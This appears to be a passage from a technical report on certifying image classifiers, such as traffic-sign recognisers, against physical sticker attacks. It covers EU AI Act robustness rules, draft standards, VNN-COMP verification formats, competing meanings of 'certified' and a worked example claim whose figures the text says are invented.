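Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, last updated October 2026). The amendment moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

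The article doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. Future rules under those laws must take the article's requirements into account, and EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act.

European standards will turn the article's general wording into specific requirements. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that products following it meet the legal requirements it covers. Robustness and cybersecurity are getting separate standards. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, shows that work on the robustness standard began on 4 August 2026 and lists no draft. The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, has been out for comment since May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027.

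*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes natural robustness as robustness to changes that nobody designed to cause errors, such as a hospital's switch to a new X-ray machine. A two-level claim about a chosen sticker in random weather covers both this kind of change and a deliberate one, so it may need both standards.

The cybersecurity draft's definition of model evasion covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, which includes a sticker on a stop sign. A bright sticker may not meet the draft's definition of an adversarial example, which mentions artificial noise patterns and requires a "small perturbation". The draft has clauses on adversarial testing, the attacker's knowledge and acceptance criteria, but it offers no guarantee against all possible attacks.

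The claim that no standard verification framework covers physical attacks is right about the practical details. Neither ISO's statistical draft nor EASA's summary specifies which physical attacks to test, what confidence to require or when a renderer is accurate enough. But the claim is too broad if it means that standards omit lighting and weather, or that their definitions exclude stickers.

### What VNN-COMP standardises

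Researchers have gone further than regulators in agreeing on a common format, though mainly for changes to pixels. VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, gives every verifier the same two files: the network in ONNX, a widely used exchange format, and the property to check in VNN-LIB, a text format.

For a 32 × 32 colour image, the second file gives a lower and an upper limit for each of the 3,072 inputs. If an input is 0.40 and may change by 0.03, its limits are 0.37 and 0.43. The file then describes an error, such as a score for "yield" that is at least as high as the score for "stop". Within the time limit, the verifier has to prove that no permitted input produces this error or find one that does. Anyone can check a reported error by running the network on that input.

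These files make results comparable and easy to reuse. Durand and colleagues could reuse the competition's networks for their camera tests, but they had to choose the movements and ranges themselves. Other teams have made different choices, so an assessor can't rank the published methods for camera movement by their certified accuracy.

The inputs in a VNN-LIB file don't have to be pixels. Brückner and Lomuscio describe blur by adding a layer in front of the network that takes only the blur strength as input. The network file can hold this enlarged network, and the VNN-LIB file can hold the permitted range of strengths. Neither file can record how likely each strength is or show whether the layer behaves like a real camera.

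A counterpart for physical attacks would need shared scenes that include shapes, materials and light levels. Some should have matching photographs, so that teams can measure the gap between simulation and reality. The organisers could keep other scenes secret until developers have submitted their networks, so that developers can't train on them.

The camera model would have to be shared code with fixed settings for the lens, exposure, noise and image processing, because small differences between two copies of a renderer could make an error appear in one and not the other. Teams could check their copies against reference images, with a permitted difference for each pixel. A team that reports an error should submit the rendered image and the conditions that produced it.

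The parameter ranges should use physical units, such as a sticker's width in centimetres, and separate what the attacker chooses from what varies by chance. Conditions that vary by chance also need a probability distribution.

Teams should fix the number of trials in advance, then report it with the number of failures, the statistical method and the confidence level, and list undecided cases in a separate column. The rules should also account for the number of claims. To have 99% confidence that 1,000 submitted bounds are all true, each needs a confidence level of 99.999%. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 would then take about 11,500 error-free renders per claim, up from about 4,600.

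### The meanings of "certified"

Durand and colleagues describe statistical verification as incomplete, with weaker guarantees than formal methods, and argue that regulated industries need formal guarantees. Some researchers would therefore reserve the word "certified" for sound proofs. A buyer who reads "certified" could then expect no exceptions within the stated set, whereas the failures behind a 0.1% failure rate may all come from the one sticker that an attacker would print.

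Researchers who use randomised smoothing call their results certified, although the results depend on a sample. Dietrich and colleagues apply the term "statistical certification" to a bound on the average failure rate. People who favour this wider use of the term can point out that formal proofs also carry risks, such as the error that Durand and colleagues had to correct in their code. A 1% chance of an unlucky sample may be a smaller risk than a wrong tone curve.

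The confidence level matters less in this dispute because it is easy to raise. An assessor should first ask whether a certificate covers the worst case or an average, and then what its confidence level is.

Regulators use "certification" in another sense, to mean the approval of a whole system. EUROCAE's working group, for example, supports the certification of aeronautical systems, in which a neural network may be one component. An authority could approve an aircraft whose runway detector has no robustness proof if another system reliably catches the detector's errors. It could also reject an aircraft whose detector has many proofs if the pilots can't tell when the detector has failed.

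A supplier who advertises a "certified" network may lead a buyer to assume that an authority has approved it when none has. The description "proved correct for every camera shift of up to 10 cm" is much harder to misunderstand.

### A model claim for a stop sign

The following claim is for a traffic-sign classifier that uses PatchCleanser's masks. It combines a patch certificate for each picture with random sampling of the viewing conditions. The figures are invented, but the share of certified pictures, 61%, is close to the 60% that Saxena and colleagues achieved on German signs.

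| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | A fixed version of the network and masking software, which receives a 128 × 128 pixel crop filled by a 75 cm stop sign |
| Failure | Any label other than "stop" for a single picture |
| Perturbation set | One flat sticker with any pattern, anywhere on the sign, that fits inside an upright 6 cm square |
| Distribution | Distances spread evenly from 5 to 15 m; daylight and cloud drawn from a year of local weather records; clean, dry signs |
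| Renderer | A named version that works in units of light and uses laboratory measurements of the sign's materials |
| Camera model | Focal length of 2,000 pixels, 3 × 3 pixel blur, measured sensor noise, fixed exposure, simple demosaicing, no compression |
| Sample | 10,000 independent renders of the sign without a sticker, a number set in advance; 6,100 have a patch certificate for a region of 20 × 20 pixels |
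| Result | At 99% confidence, a sticker from the set could cause a failure in at most 40.2% of conditions drawn from the distribution |
| Untested assumptions | The sticker changes no pixels outside the region and doesn't shift the crop; renders match photographs; the weather records suit the roads where the car will drive |

The certified region's size in pixels has to correspond to the sticker's size in centimetres. At 15 m, a 6 cm sticker is 8 pixels wide in the camera's image. Blur, demosaicing and enlargement of the crop spread the sticker's effects over at most 18 pixels, which fits within the region.

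The claim should also expire when the network, the camera software or the sign's design changes, and the system should then be tested again. ISO's draft similarly recommends rechecking robustness when new hardware changes the network's numerical precision.

An assessor would probably first challenge the camera model's assumption that the sticker changes no pixels outside the region. All 6,100 patch certificates depend on this assumption, so none applies if a sticker alters the whole picture. A white sticker could do this by scattering light inside the lens, or by making the camera choose a shorter exposure if the production model doesn't keep the exposure fixed. Extra renders can't reveal an effect that the camera model leaves out. If the weather records are wrong, by contrast, the 40.2% may be too low, but each certificate still holds for its own picture.

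A simple laboratory test could show whether a sticker changes pixels outside the region it is assumed to affect. The assessor would mount the production camera in front of a sign in steady light, take 100 photographs with a black sticker and 100 with a white one, and compare the two averages at each pixel. If the noise at each pixel has a standard deviation of 2 levels out of 255, each average is accurate to about 0.2 levels, so a difference of 2 levels outside the region would stand out clearly. If the assessor found such a difference, the claim would need a larger region or an allowance for small changes across the whole picture, which PatchCleanser's proof doesn't include.

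Even if the assumption passes this test, a bound of 40.2% is far too high to justify relying on the classifier alone. The assessor could still accept it as evidence for choosing between two classifiers, or for working out how often a second safeguard, such as a map of known stop signs, would have to catch an error.
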